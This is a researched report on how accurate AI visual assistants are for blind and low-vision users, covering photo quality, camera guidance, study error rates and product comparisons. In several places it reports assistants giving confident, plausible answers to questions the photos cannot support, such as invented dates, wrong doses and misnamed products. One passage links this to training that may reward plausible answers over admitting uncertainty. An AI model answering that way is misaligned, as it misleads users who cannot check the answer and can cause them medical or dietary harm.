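# How reliable AI visual assistants are for blind people, and how far users can trust them

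## What AI visual assistants do and how blind people use them

An AI visual assistant is a phone app or wearable device, such as camera glasses, that describes camera images aloud. The user points the camera at something, listens to the description, and can then ask questions about it by speaking or typing. Blind people and people with low vision (sight too limited for a task even with glasses) use these assistants to read their mail, tell two cans apart, match clothes or find out what is in an unfamiliar room. Be My Eyes (2026), the company that runs one of the best-known assistants, says that 340 million people worldwide are blind or have low vision, and that 90 percent of them live in emerging economies, where most accessibility tools are unavailable or unaffordable.

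AI visual assistants use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and replies in text. Researchers call its task, answering ordinary-language questions about an image or video, visual question answering. In a typical design, one part of the model divides the photo into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. A second part, a language model like those in ordinary chatbots, takes in those numbers along with the question and builds the reply piece by piece, at each step picking a likely continuation given the picture and the text so far. The model follows the same procedure when the relevant patch is blurred, so it can still produce a likely word. A statement in the reply that the image does not support is called a hallucination.

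### From the camera to the ear

A blind person alone at home might use an AI visual assistant to find a bag of salad in the fridge and check whether it is past its date. This will probably take two photos, and things can go wrong well before the assistant answers.

The first photo has to contain the bag, but the user can't check the screen, so the bag may be half out of the frame, behind a milk carton, or too close for the lens to focus. The app then sends the photo to the model, which in many products runs on a company's server. Some systems shrink large photos on the way, which can make small print illegible even if it was sharp in the original. Sending photos to a server is becoming optional, though. Envision (2026), a maker of apps and glasses for blind people, announced in April 2026 that it was working with Google and the chip designer Arm to run scene description and visual question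 answering on the phone itself.

Next the model has to pick out the bag and give its position. It can mistake spinach for salad, or identify the right bag but give a position that doesn't help, since "on the left" in the photo is on the user's left only if the phone was pointing straight ahead. Finding things in a fridge can take patience. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) followed 11 blind people as they used Be My AI, the assistant in the Be My Eyes app, for ten days. One of them needed ten exchanges with it to find the ranch dressing.

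With the bag in hand, the user takes a second photo and asks for the date. If the date is on the other side or hidden in a crease of shiny plastic, the question is unanswerable, meaning that the image does not contain enough information to answer it. The assistant should then abstain by saying that the date is not visible, preferably with advice to turn the bag over, rather than giving a plausible date. One participant in the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues asked about a bag of salad and received the reply "February 2024".

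Speech input and output add further errors. Dictation software can mishear the question, and a synthetic voice can read "05/06" correctly without making clear whether it means June 5 or May 6. Users can also miss the important detail in a long answer. In the diary part of that study, the app's replies totaled a median of 160 words per interaction, compared with 10 from the user.

Small failure rates add up over a chain like this. If framing, processing, finding, reading and listening each went right 95 percent of the time, independently of one another, the user would end up with the right date about 77 percent of the time. (The figures are invented, and in practice the stages are not independent, because one bad photo can spoil several of them at once.)

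### Why a wrong answer is hard to notice

A blind person who asks an app for the date on a packet usually can't check the answer by looking, as a sighted person could, and the answer itself gives little sign of whether it is correct. Disability World's *Assistive technology for blind people* (2026), a survey of current products, warns that every AI description tool will sometimes invent a price or an expiry date, in "the same fluent, certain tone it uses when it is right".

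The participant with the salad caught the mistake because the date was absurd. "I knew it couldn't be that old," she told the researchers. If it had been wrong by only three days, she would have had no reason to doubt it. A few others in the same study accepted wrong answers that they could not easily check, mostly about text in complicated layouts such as microwave control panels. *Beyond Visual Perception* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 14 blind and low-vision users of Be My AI, who had received descriptions of things that did not exist. They dealt with these errors by relying on their memory of the space, sounds, their own judgment or another person. All of these methods require either a clue that something is wrong or someone to help, and for many wrong answers users have neither.

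Users need calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how often the assistant is right on that kind of question. Suppose an assistant names colors correctly 19 times in 20 and reads crumpled date stamps correctly 12 times in 20. Someone with calibrated trust would rely on it to choose a shirt but get a second opinion on a salad's date. Acting on a wrong answer is over-reliance. Someone who trusts the assistant too little may throw away good food or put off a two-minute job until a neighbor comes home.

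To judge how far to trust an assistant, users need to find out which of its past answers were wrong. A user who is told that a can of beans holds peaches will discover the mistake on opening it, but one who is told that a navy sweater is black may never find out.

### From crowd workers to live video

In the first widely studied systems, people answered the questions that AI models answer now. VizWiz, introduced in 2010, let blind users upload a photo with a recorded spoken question, and online crowd workers sent back a text answer after some time. Xie and colleagues point out that this format of one photo and one question suited simple requests but was awkward for anything that needed context. Researchers still test models on the large collection of real photos and questions that blind people submitted to VizWiz.

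Automated apps followed, including Microsoft's Seeing AI, which had separate functions for narrow tasks such as reading short text and recognizing banknotes. It also described photos automatically. It was fast, and some of its functions worked offline, but users could not have a conversation with it about an arbitrary photo.

That changed in 2023, when OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March with Be My Eyes as a launch partner. Be My AI was officially released on September 25. The user takes a photo, the app describes it in general terms, and the user can then ask follow-up questions. At the time of the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, users could not send a question with the first photo. Six of the 11 participants found this a serious limitation because they had to sit through the description before they could ask their question.

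Since then, visual assistants have moved into smart glasses, and video has begun to replace still photos. In November 2024, Meta added a feature to its Ray-Ban Meta glasses that lets blind wearers call a Be My Eyes volunteer, in addition to getting AI descriptions on request. In May 2025, Google extended camera sharing in Gemini Live, its spoken AI assistant, to iPhones and made it free. MacRumors (2025) noted that this could give blind people a running spoken description of their surroundings. However, a model that accepts video does not necessarily interpret moving scenes well.

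### The main products in December 2026

The newest of the large products is Google's Guided Vision, a mode of Gemini Live for blind and low-vision users that came out on October 1, 2026. According to Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*, it gives live descriptions, takes follow-up questions and helps users aim the camera by telling them to pan right, tilt down or step back, for example. Google's own description of the feature, reposted on the blind users' forum AppleVis, mentions tasks similar to the fridge example, such as reading fine print on a food label and finding an item on a shelf. Google developed Guided Vision with Aira, a company that sells remote help from trained sighted agents. Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026), which quotes Google's launch material, reports that Aira interpreted data for tens of thousands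 of hours and that more than 1,000 of its testers tried the model. Neither figure measures how often the answers are right.

Apple has built similar functions into the iPhone. Apple (2026) announced in May that users of VoiceOver, its screen reader (software that reads the display aloud), would be able to press a button, ask about whatever is in the camera view and follow up in their own words. Magnifier, an app for people with low vision, would get the same feature. The new iPhone operating system, iOS 27, came out on September 15. In *勝手に選出👑iOS 27の便利な新機能Top3*, LUCA (2026), a blind VoiceOver user, ranks the descriptions of images and screens first among the new features and notes that many of the AI functions need an iPhone 15 Pro or later.

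| Assistant | Form | What it does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be My AI (Be My Eyes) | Free phone app | Describes a photo and takes follow-up questions; one tap calls a sighted volunteer | Disability World |
| Seeing AI (Microsoft) | Free app, iPhone and Android | Reads short text and banknotes; gives longer AI descriptions; answers questions about documents | Disability World |
| Lookout (Google) | Free Android app | Answers questions about a photo | Disability World |
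| Guided Vision (Google) | Mode of Gemini Live, Android 9 or newer | Describes live video, answers questions and helps with aiming | Keverenge |
| VoiceOver and Magnifier (Apple) | Part of the iPhone | Answer questions about the camera view | Apple |
| Ally (Envision) | Free app; glasses sold separately | Answers open-ended questions; strong at reading documents | Disability World |
| Ray-Ban Meta (Meta) | Consumer camera glasses | Describes the scene on request; calls a volunteer hands-free | Disability World |
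| OrCam MyEye (OrCam) | Camera that clips onto glasses | Reads text and recognizes objects without a phone or a connection | Disability World |

The glasses have reached people beyond early adopters. *Partnership gifts Ray-Ban Meta Glasses to blind veterans in Detroit* (Lindblom, 2026) reports that two blindness organizations gave away 20 pairs in September 2026.

The makers of these assistants warn against some uses. Google says Guided Vision is not for navigation or obstacle detection and does not replace a white cane. Be My AI's terms of service rule out using it as a mobility aid. Apple warns against relying on VoiceOver and Magnifier for navigation, in high-risk situations, or for diagnosing or treating any medical condition. The advertising is less cautious. Apple's *All Day Long*, a film about parents with disabilities, opens with a woman with low vision holding her iPhone over a pregnancy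 test, and Magnifier reports "two vertical red lines in the result window". The film may comply with Apple's warning, since the app only describes the lines and the woman draws the conclusion, but a miscounted line would be as bad for her as a wrong diagnosis.

### What people ask for

McDonnall collected comments from early users of Be My AI in 2023 for *Remote Sighted Assistance App Use and Thoughts About "Sighted" Assistance*. They wrote about using it for photos from friends, food labels, menus, matching clothes and the markings on a stove knob. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues counted requests in 363 diary interactions. Users wanted more description in 40 percent of them, particular text in 20 percent, the location or orientation of something in 10 percent, and the identity of an object in 9 percent. Identification had made up 44 percent of the questions in VizWiz. The researchers attribute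 the difference to Be My AI's opening description, which usually names the object before anyone has to ask.

Localization questions are about where something is, how far away it is, or where it is in relation to something else. The researchers describe them as a new category compared with VizWiz, and people ask them despite the mobility clause in the terms of service. Reaching for a jar is not really navigation, but both depend on the assistant getting positions right.

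About 81 percent of the diary interactions took place indoors and 88 percent in familiar surroundings, and in 85 percent the user was in no hurry. In 67 percent the user was alone, so no sighted person was there to check the answer. The study asked participants to submit at least 25 interactions each and to experiment with ways of steering the app, so the diary may differ somewhat from their unprompted use.

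### Sighted help at a distance

Blind people who doubt an AI assistant's answer can still call a sighted person. Be My Eyes began as a service for such calls about ten years before its AI features matured. Its users make free video calls to untrained sighted volunteers. Its Winter '25 release made full high-definition video the default for these calls, which should help with small print. Aira connects users with trained professional agents. Users pay for minutes unless they are somewhere that sponsors access, such as some airports, campuses and workplaces.

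Be My Eyes (2026) reported in April that it had reached one million users and ten million volunteers. Its chief executive, Mike Buckley, told Double Tap in *Be My Eyes Surpasses 1 Million Users and Launches Foundation* that about 16,000 new users join each month and that a new nonprofit foundation is meant to keep advanced AI tools free.

Estimates of how many blind people use remote assistance vary widely with the group counted. In the 2023 survey that McDonnall reports, about 64 percent of 325 blind and low-vision respondents used a remote assistance app at least monthly. Among those users, 83 percent used Be My Eyes and 66 percent used Aira, so many used both. Roughly a fifth opened an app at least daily, and 45 percent rated it very important or essential to their daily lives. But the respondents came from a study of technology at work and were employed or looking for a job, so they probably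 use the apps more than blind people in general. Worldwide, Be My Eyes has one million users among 340 million blind and low-vision people, or about three in a thousand.

In the same survey, 69 percent of app users said their preference for human or AI help depended on the task, 28 percent largely preferred a human and under 3 percent preferred AI. Be My AI was new at the time and ran on GPT-4, which later models have long surpassed, so preferences may well have changed since. The reasons people gave are less dated. One respondent valued managing without sighted help and staying more anonymous, and another liked using the AI for sensitive matters that were uncomfortable to raise with a volunteer. A third appreciated the detailed descriptions but would not rely on the service "for crucial tasks that require a high degree of reliability".

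## Taking a usable photo without seeing it

*It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who use AI to identify food, toiletries and other packaged goods. About two-thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photo was the hardest part. Most respondents usually needed two or three photos, and only 23 percent needed just one.

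### How a photo loses the evidence

Answering a question about a photo depends on specific details, such as the digits of a date or the word "decaf". Poor framing can cut off those details or leave them out entirely. An unsteady hand or a lens focused at the wrong distance blurs letters together, so small print becomes unreadable first, while a large logo may stay readable. In a dark room, the camera gathers light for longer, which adds blur. A lamp reflected in shiny plastic causes glare, leaving a white patch where the print should be. On a can or bottle, letters look narrower as the label curves away, and the back isn't in the photo at all.

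The largest count of these flaws, now mostly of historical interest, comes from *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (Chiu, Zhao and Gurari, 2020). Five crowd workers looked at each of 39,181 photos that blind people had taken with the VizWiz app. Of these photos, 51.6 percent had quality flaws. The workers found poor framing in 55.6 percent, blur in 41.0 percent and a sideways or upside-down view in 17.5 percent. Fewer photos were too dark (5.6 percent), too bright (5.3 percent) or blocked by a finger or another object (3.6 percent). The framing figure can exceed the overall figure because a label needed only two of the five votes, so a photo that two workers called flawless and two others called badly framed counted as both.

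The rare flaws were the most likely to make a photo unrecognizable. Just over 40 percent of the photos with bad lighting or an obstruction were unrecognizable, compared with 14.8 percent of all photos and 8.3 percent of rotated ones. Phone cameras have improved a good deal since VizWiz started in 2010, so blur and darkness are probably less common today, but users still have to aim the camera themselves.

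A recognizable photo may also lack the answer to the user's question. In the VizWiz data, 28.7 percent of questions were unanswerable, and the share rose to 58.7 percent when the photo was unrecognizable. But only 30.2 percent of the unanswerable questions came with an unrecognizable photo. With the rest, sighted people could usually tell what the photo showed, but the answer wasn't in it. A typical case is a sharp picture of the wrong side of a box.

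### What flawed photos do to the answers

Garg and colleagues also measured how much these flaws affect newer models. They took 1,859 VizWiz photos of single products and asked four vision-language models to identify each one. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the type of product, the brand and the variety, so "Campbell's soup" was not enough for a can of chicken corn chowder.

| Flaws in the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
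|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Two or more flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| All flawed photos | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

The best model's failure rate rose from about one in 66 photos to one in four. Sighted researchers had identified every product in the set, sometimes with the help of a web search, so the photos contained enough evidence. Because the test includes only photos they could identify, it leaves out the worst ones that blind people take. The strict scoring also counts an answer with a missing flavor as a failure, so the failures may not all be invented answers.

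One blurry photo showed a can of light red kidney beans. GPT-4.1 identified it, but Gemini described sliced strawberries in syrup, Llama tomato soup and Molmo turkey chili. A model that can't make out the letters can still detect a white can with something reddish on the label and guess any product that fits. Guessing from partial information sometimes works, as when GPT-4.1 and Gemini both recognized a bag of Tide Pods from fragments of the name. But when the brand name on a 12-pack of Sprite Zero was out of the frame, GPT-4.1 identified it as Dr Pepper and the other three models as Pepsi.

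A model can also give a partial answer. Llama read "Lemon Head" on a blurred candy box but missed "& Friends" and "chewy", because large letters are easier to read than small ones when blurred. A third possible response is to say that the photo isn't good enough. The researchers told the models to avoid vague language, so their test can't show how often a model would say this unprompted.

Very small changes in aim can decide whether a model succeeds. All four models failed on a blurry, sideways photo of a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, with half of the "M" cut off. Three of the four got it right in a second photo that was still blurry and sideways but showed the whole "M". The user could not have known how close the first photo was to working.

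Curved packaging seems to interfere more with reading the full text than with identifying the product. Survey respondents complained about eye drop bottles and about having to keep turning cans to piece the text together. Yet GPT-4.1 identified 98.8 percent of products with rounded labels in clean photos, and in flawed photos it did slightly better on rounded labels than on flat ones. This is probably because a brand name fits on the visible part of a can, while instructions and ingredients run around it. The researchers could not reliably check ingredient lists or expiration dates, so the test provides little evidence about the text that curved labels hide.

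GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash date from 2025, and much stronger models have replaced them. The gap between clean and flawed photos has probably narrowed, though by how much is unclear. Researchers are also training models to cope with damaged images. *Robust-R1* (2025) describes a model that works out what is wrong with an image and how this affects its contents before answering. It beat the models it was compared with on a benchmark of realistic damage. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a model that generates a restored image when damage hides critical evidence, then uses it to help answer. This could work well for a blurred logo but seems riskier for a blurred date, because the restored digits may be a guess. Restoration also cannot recover what the photo didn't capture, such as the back of a bottle.

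### When another photo helps

VizWiz typically took nearly two minutes to reply to a single photo. With a conversational assistant, the user can try again with another photo. In the diary study of Be My AI by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, a photo lacked the answer in roughly one in six of the 363 interactions. Users resolved about two-thirds of these cases (10.44 percent of all interactions) by sending more photos, and the rest (5.49 percent) remained unanswerable.

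Asking again about the same photo gives the assistant no new evidence and may only produce another guess. Conversation helps because it lets the user add another photo, but the user first has to learn that the original was inadequate, work out what to change, and have the patience to try again. One participant wanted the instructions for a razor, took three photos of the box without capturing them, and gave up. The diary participants were rarely in a hurry, so people with less time might well give up sooner.

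The researchers compared their 5.49 percent with 7 percent for VizWiz, from a sample of 495 questions. The apparent improvement is modest against that figure but much larger against the 28.7 percent in the far bigger VizWiz collection that Chiu and colleagues used. The samples and the labeling differed, so the two-thirds rescue rate within the diary is better evidence that conversation helps than either comparison with VizWiz.

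### What camera guidance has to do

Good guidance depends on what the user wants to know. If the user wants to know the color of a shirt, a photo with half the shirt missing will do, and asking for a retake wastes time. If the user wants a washing instruction, the app has to find the care tag and check that all the text is in view and legible. If it isn't, the app has to identify the cause, because each cause needs a different instruction: "move back" for a label that overflows the picture, "hold still" for a shaking hand, or "turn the can" for text that runs around the side.

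When a label runs off the left edge of the picture, the user can move the phone left or the object right, so an app that says "left" should also say which one to move. Otherwise the user can easily go the wrong way. The app should check the picture again after each movement and tell the user when to stop, because a user given only a direction, without an amount or a stop signal, may move too far.

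Be My AI gave much more general advice in the diary study. It told people to make sure the room was well lit, hold the camera steady or adjust the angle, although the usual problem was poor focus or an object partly out of the picture. One participant wanted the kind of cues the iPhone camera gives, such as "centered", "tilt left" and "tilt right". Another used her hand as a starting point that she could feel. She told Be My AI that she would photograph her hand touching a bottle and asked whether to go left, right, up or down.

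General advice fails because it names a condition the user can't see without explaining how to achieve it. In the interviews by Xie and colleagues, a blind woman recalled being asked to put a label in the frame: "I didn't know how to put the label on the frame." Another participant was searching in the dark until a human helper told her to turn on the lights. She expected that an AI would only have told her the room was dark. In Garg and colleagues' survey, only six of the 86 respondents felt very or extremely confident that they knew why the app had rejected a photo.

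Models used to be poor at choosing which way to move the camera. *Right this way* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested them on 821 VizWiz questions with photos. For each, a model had to choose between moving the camera left, right, up or down, leaving it alone, or concluding that no movement would help. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, chose the correct movement for 19 percent of the 291 photos that needed one. Random choice among the six options would give about 17 percent. Wrong answers were often the opposite of the correct direction, which would take the user further from the target.

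Training helped considerably. The researchers cropped photos in which they knew where the answer was, and when a crop made the model fail, they taught it the movement that would undo the crop. The best of the smaller open models was right on only 52 percent of the photos that needed a movement. The task was also simpler than real aiming, since it left out distance, focus, lighting and diagonal movements.

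The GPT-4o result is probably out of date. *VISTA* (2026), which plans camera viewpoints for illustrating tasks with household appliances, includes a small test of whether models can tell which way an appliance or one of its parts faces. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, identified the front in 93 percent of 68 cases, compared with 56 percent for GPT-4o. Finding the front of an oven requires some of the same spatial understanding as guiding someone's hand, although the test used a set of prepared views and did not involve guiding anyone.

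### Guidance in products and prototypes

Existing tools differ mainly in whether they help before or after the user takes the photo. *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (2026) describes a prototype that helps blind people who sell things online before they take the photo. It looks for the item ten times a second and announces its position on a three-by-three grid. When the item is in the center, the user taps to take the photo. Four blind or low-vision people compared the prototype with Seeing AI and with an iPad's own camera, used with the VoiceOver screen reader.

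| Tool | When it helps | What the user gets | Test or survey result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing AI | While aiming | Beeps as an object or barcode comes into view | 14 positive comments, 27 mixed or negative (Garg and colleagues); 123 pixels off center on average (*Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge*) |
| Be My AI | After the photo | A warning about quality, with a suggestion to retake the photo, ask about it or call a volunteer | 26 positive comments, 21 mixed or negative (Garg and colleagues) |
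| iPad camera with VoiceOver | While aiming | Spoken feedback | 127 pixels off center (*Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge*) |
| Grid prototype | While aiming | The item's position on a grid | 46 pixels off center (*Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge*) |

The prototype's lead is large, but with four participants it is only a promising sign. Centering is also an incomplete measure, since a centered bottle can still face away from the camera. Users of Seeing AI similarly complained that the beeps can push them to fit a whole object into view when they only care about a small part of it. One called finding a barcode "a game of hot and cold".

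Google's Guided Vision gives live aiming instructions and comes closest to what users in these studies asked for, but its launch figures don't measure how well the instructions work.

For now, human helpers give the best guidance. *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2024) quotes a woman whose volunteer asked what temperature she wanted, then told her to keep turning the thermostat until it reached 71. He knew her goal, watched the effect of each movement and told her when she was done. Some respondents to Garg and colleagues' survey had learned from Aira's agents how to angle a camera.

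People with tremors or limited dexterity may be unable to follow even excellent guidance, and some respondents described having to control their breathing to avoid blur. Garg and colleagues therefore argue that developers should improve the models first instead of leaving the work to users. That seems right for blur and rotation, since a sighted person can often still read the photo, but someone still has to turn the package if the answer is on the other side.

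### One bottle, four photos

One diary participant had particular trouble photographing bottles. She asked Be My AI how to improve her picture and tried many angles and distances, but never got a clear photo. In an invented example that goes better, a man wants to know how much floor cleaner to put in a bucket of water, and the label reads "Add 2 capfuls to 5 liters of water".

His first photo shows the front of the bottle, so the app can name the product but not the dose. If it gave a typical dose for floor cleaners, it would be guessing. A useful reply would be that the directions are probably on the back, so he should keep the phone where it is and turn the bottle halfway around.

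The second photo shows the back, but the line curves out of sight after "Add 2 c". The risk is greatest here, because the app could complete the line as "2 cups", which sounds natural but would be badly wrong. The app should report that the line is incomplete and ask him to turn the bottle slightly, bringing the side on his right toward the phone.

The third photo shows the rest of the line, but the ceiling lamp has left a white streak over the number of liters. Advice to improve the lighting could lead him to switch on a second lamp and make the glare worse. The assistant should tell him that a reflection is covering a number, and that tipping the top of the bottle slightly toward the phone should move the reflection.

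The fourth photo shows "capfuls to 5 liters of water". The start of the line has turned out of view, so the app has to combine this photo with the second one to give him the whole instruction.

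## How accurate descriptions and answers about photos are

An assistant can give a wrong answer even when the photo contains the right one. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks and compared what an assistant told them with what their photos showed. The assistant's first descriptions almost never contained false statements, but its answers to follow-up questions were wholly or partly wrong more than a fifth of the time.

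### Two weeks with GPT-4o

The study ran from October to December 2024. Commercial apps give researchers no way to collect usage data, so the team built its own iPhone app, VisionPal, modeled on Seeing AI. The user took a photo, heard a description and could then ask questions in a chat. The app used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The team instructed the model to describe each photo in one sentence, partly to give participants a reason to ask for more, and gave it no other instructions about how to behave.

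Thirteen participants were blind and seven had low vision, and all had used Seeing AI or Be My AI before. The researchers suggested that participants make at least one diary entry a day and warned them not to base critical decisions on the AI alone. They collected 551 entries, about two-thirds of them from homes. Participants asked 626 follow-up questions across 375 of the entries.

The researchers gave each description 3 points if it had no hallucinations, 2 if it had one, and 1 if it had two or more. The average was 2.91, and 91.8 percent of descriptions got 3 points. Only four got 1 point. In one of those, GPT-4o described a charger for watch batteries as a dial for adjusting volume or light.

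The researchers first judged whether each photo showed enough to answer the question about it, and found 549 questions answerable. They then sorted the responses into seven groups.

| Response | Meaning | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Answers the whole question without errors | 311 | 56.6% |
| Partially correct | Leaves something out but contains nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partially incorrect | Mixes true and false information | 43 | 7.8% |
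| Incorrect | Contains only false information | 79 | 14.4% |
| Abstained | States that it cannot give the information | 59 | 10.8% |
| No response | Technical failure | 18 | 3.3% |
| Ignored | Gives only unrelated information | 4 | 0.7% |

The two incorrect groups together make up 122 responses, or 22.2 percent of a total that includes abstentions and technical failures. Among the 468 responses that addressed the question, 26 percent were at least partly false, which is closer to the risk that an answer a user hears is wrong.

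Despite these results, participants rated their satisfaction at 4.13 out of 5 on average and their trust at 3.76. Low ratings often came from people who had found out that the answer was wrong, so an answer with an unnoticed error could still get a top rating.

### Why answering is harder than describing

Part of the gap exists because a description can leave out details that an answer needs. A one-sentence description of a medicine bottle can mention the white bottle and blue cap and omit the small print, but the assistant has to read the small print to answer a question about the dose. Participants in the diary study typically asked about details that were easy to overlook, or wanted a label read word for word, so their questions covered harder parts of the photo than a description would.

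Answers also tend to contain more facts that could be wrong. Someone who asks for cooking instructions needs a temperature, a time and perhaps the number of servings, and one wrong figure makes the answer partially incorrect. The 91.8 percent applies only to very short descriptions, because apps that describe a photo at greater length have more chances to include something false.

The scoring rules widen the gap further, because a description lost no points for leaving things out. *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues, 2024), an earlier diary study from the same group, describes a woman who photographed a chapel to check whether she could have it to herself. The description mentioned no people, so she concluded it was empty. Under the newer study's scoring rules, a description that missed someone in the chapel would still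 have earned full marks.

Omissions matter a good deal to users. Garg and colleagues asked 86 survey respondents how often they ran into various errors. Respondents reported accurate captions that lacked critical information most often and completely made-up captions least often. One respondent complained that the AI could report everything on a lipstick except the name of the color.

A fairer comparison counts only false statements. About 8 percent of the descriptions contained a false statement, compared with 22 percent of the responses to questions, so a real difference remains.

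Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues think the models' training is a likely cause. Developers tune chat models on people's ratings of their answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback), and raters may prefer a plausible answer to "I am unsure". GPT-4o tended to answer confidently even when the text was unreadable, which would fit this explanation. But the study did not compare models trained in different ways, and the harder questions and longer answers could alone account for much of the gap.

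### Which questions go wrong

The error rate depended heavily on what people asked about. The researchers call a question "verification" when the user proposes something and asks the assistant to confirm it.

| Type of question | Example | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and graphics | "Tell me the text of the signs." | 156 | 41.0% fully or partially correct; 34.6% wholly or partly wrong; 17.9% abstained |
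| Identification | "What kind of keyboard is it?" | 121 | 57.9% correct |
| Verification | "Is there orange juice?" | 104 | 68.3% correct |
| Visual features | "What color is the shirt?" | 86 | 77.1% correct |
| Localization | "In which position is root beer?" | 21 | 31.8% wholly or partly wrong |

The remaining 61 questions were open requests for a description.

Text was the most common subject and the largest source of errors. GPT-4o gave at least partly wrong answers to 54 of the 156 text questions (35 percent), compared with 68 of the other 393 (17 percent). It abstained on 28 text questions, mostly because it treated the content as sensitive. Of its relevant answers about text, 46 percent were at least partly wrong.

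Models can identify the color of a shirt more easily than they can read print, because the shirt fills much of the photo while a line of print may cover only a small part of it. Numbers are harder to read than words because a model can infer a blurred letter in "tomato" from the rest of the word, but can't infer the missing digit in "2_0 mg".

Identification did worse than the accurate first descriptions might suggest. People often asked these questions because the description had been too general. For example, a description might say that a figurine was from the anime series *Demon Slayer* when the user wanted to know which character it was. The 68.3 percent for verification also calls for some caution, because a model that guesses on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right.

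The localization result is much less certain. The researchers list 21 of these questions, but no whole number of errors out of 21 gives 31.8 percent. Seven out of 22 does, so they probably used a slightly different count. The 77.1 percent for visual features doesn't quite fit a total of 86 either. With seven errors in 22 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 16 to 53 percent, so localization could be about as reliable as the average question that wasn't about text, or more than half the answers could be wrong.

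For text, the same calculation gives about 28 to 42 percent, so the finding that GPT-4o often misread text is better supported. Both ranges assume that the questions were independent, but the same 20 people asked them, often several about one photo, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

### How a small error becomes a large one

Many of the text errors were slight, such as a wrong digit in an address, the wrong cooking time, or 100 mg in place of 200 mg. The scoring counts these errors much like a wrong mug color, but because both doses sound plausible, someone could take half or double the intended dose and be seriously harmed.

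*Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an early report on 60 entries from six of the participants, found that people trusted the app even for advice on medical doses. In Garg and colleagues' survey, 39 of the 86 respondents said they mostly or almost always relied on AI alone to read a medication label. AI had given one respondent "completely different names of medicines than what is printed on the packet" and had told another that canned pears were peaches, to which her husband is very allergic.

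In the diary study too, GPT-4o made errors with cooking instructions, giving wrong temperatures, times and portions or leaving out the cooking time. A wrong time can burn dinner or leave chicken undercooked, and the cook may not notice undercooked chicken until after eating it.

Users discover some errors quickly. One participant got the wrong seat number on a plane and found out in the confusion of boarding. He gave that answer the lowest satisfaction score. Another asked whether there was any blue mold on his cheese, and the app replied that none was visible, but a friend saw mold. The app had only a photo, so its answer might have been correct about the photo and still wrong about the cheese. For a question like this, the user needs to know which parts of the cheese the photo shows.

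Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analyzed answers to a larger survey, which the American Foundation for the Blind collected in 2025. Of the 290 blind and low-vision people who used AI descriptions, 93 percent used them to read text, and 61 (21 percent) said an error had hurt them, compared with 9 percent of nondisabled users. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that blind users are less able to check the answers and more often use the tools for medical or financial information.

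The 21 percent is a share of people, so it can't be compared directly with the diary study's finding that 22.2 percent of responses were wrong. It also seems to include near misses. One respondent asked for the directions on a tube of skin medicine and was told to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". Another avoided serious mistakes on a tax form by checking with a human. Both caught the error in time. The survey may also miss some harm, because people couldn't report errors they never noticed.

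### What came before

GPT-4o was much better than the models blind people had used a few years before. In the earlier diary study, Gonzalez and colleagues gave 16 people an app built on Microsoft's image-description model, which Seeing AI also used. The app captioned each photo but could not read text aloud or answer questions.

Of the 316 captions, 101 (31.96 percent) mostly matched what a sighted person would see in the photo, and 114 did not match at all. Average satisfaction was 2.76 out of 5, and average trust was 2.43 out of 4. Trust in VisionPal was 3.07 when converted to the same four-point scale.

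The two studies' accuracy scores, 1.95 and 2.91 out of 3, are not directly comparable. The earlier score measured how well a caption matched a sighted person's view, so a vague caption could lose points. In the later study, only false statements lowered the score. The photos and participants also differed. Even so, the scoring rules are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because more than a third of the earlier captions missed the scene altogether.

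Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite a 2021 test by Granquist and colleagues of two older text readers, Seeing AI and an OrCam device. They read every word of flat printed material such as magazines, but only 13 percent of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles.

A specialized tool did better on eye drops. *Clinical Validation of a Handheld Deep Learning Tool* reports results for glaucoma medicines and other eye drops, with about 100 photos of each product. The tool's text-processing algorithm correctly identified the product in between 54 percent (Rocklatan) and 94 percent (Alphagan) of its photos. Every failure listed in the paper was a "no match", meaning the algorithm found no medicine that fit. For a patient holding two similar bottles, that is much safer than a confident wrong name. General-purpose models can handle far more products and questions, but they lack this safeguard.

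### How far the 2024 figures still hold

GPT-4o is now several generations old, and tests of newer models give only indirect evidence of how much has changed. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, identified nearly every product in Garg and colleagues' clear photos, but that test covered only product names and varieties, so a model could do well on it and still misread a dose.

*Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a collection of visual tasks that are difficult for AI models, shows rapid progress since then. GPT-5 scored 42, 71 and 65 percent on its three groups of tasks, while the later GPT-5.5 scored 56, 85 and 84 percent. Gemini improved more, from 35, 60 and 60 percent for 2.5 Pro to 66, 82 and 84 percent for 3.1 Pro. The tasks don't use blind people's photos, but a model that handles difficult images better will probably make fewer mistakes with those photos too.

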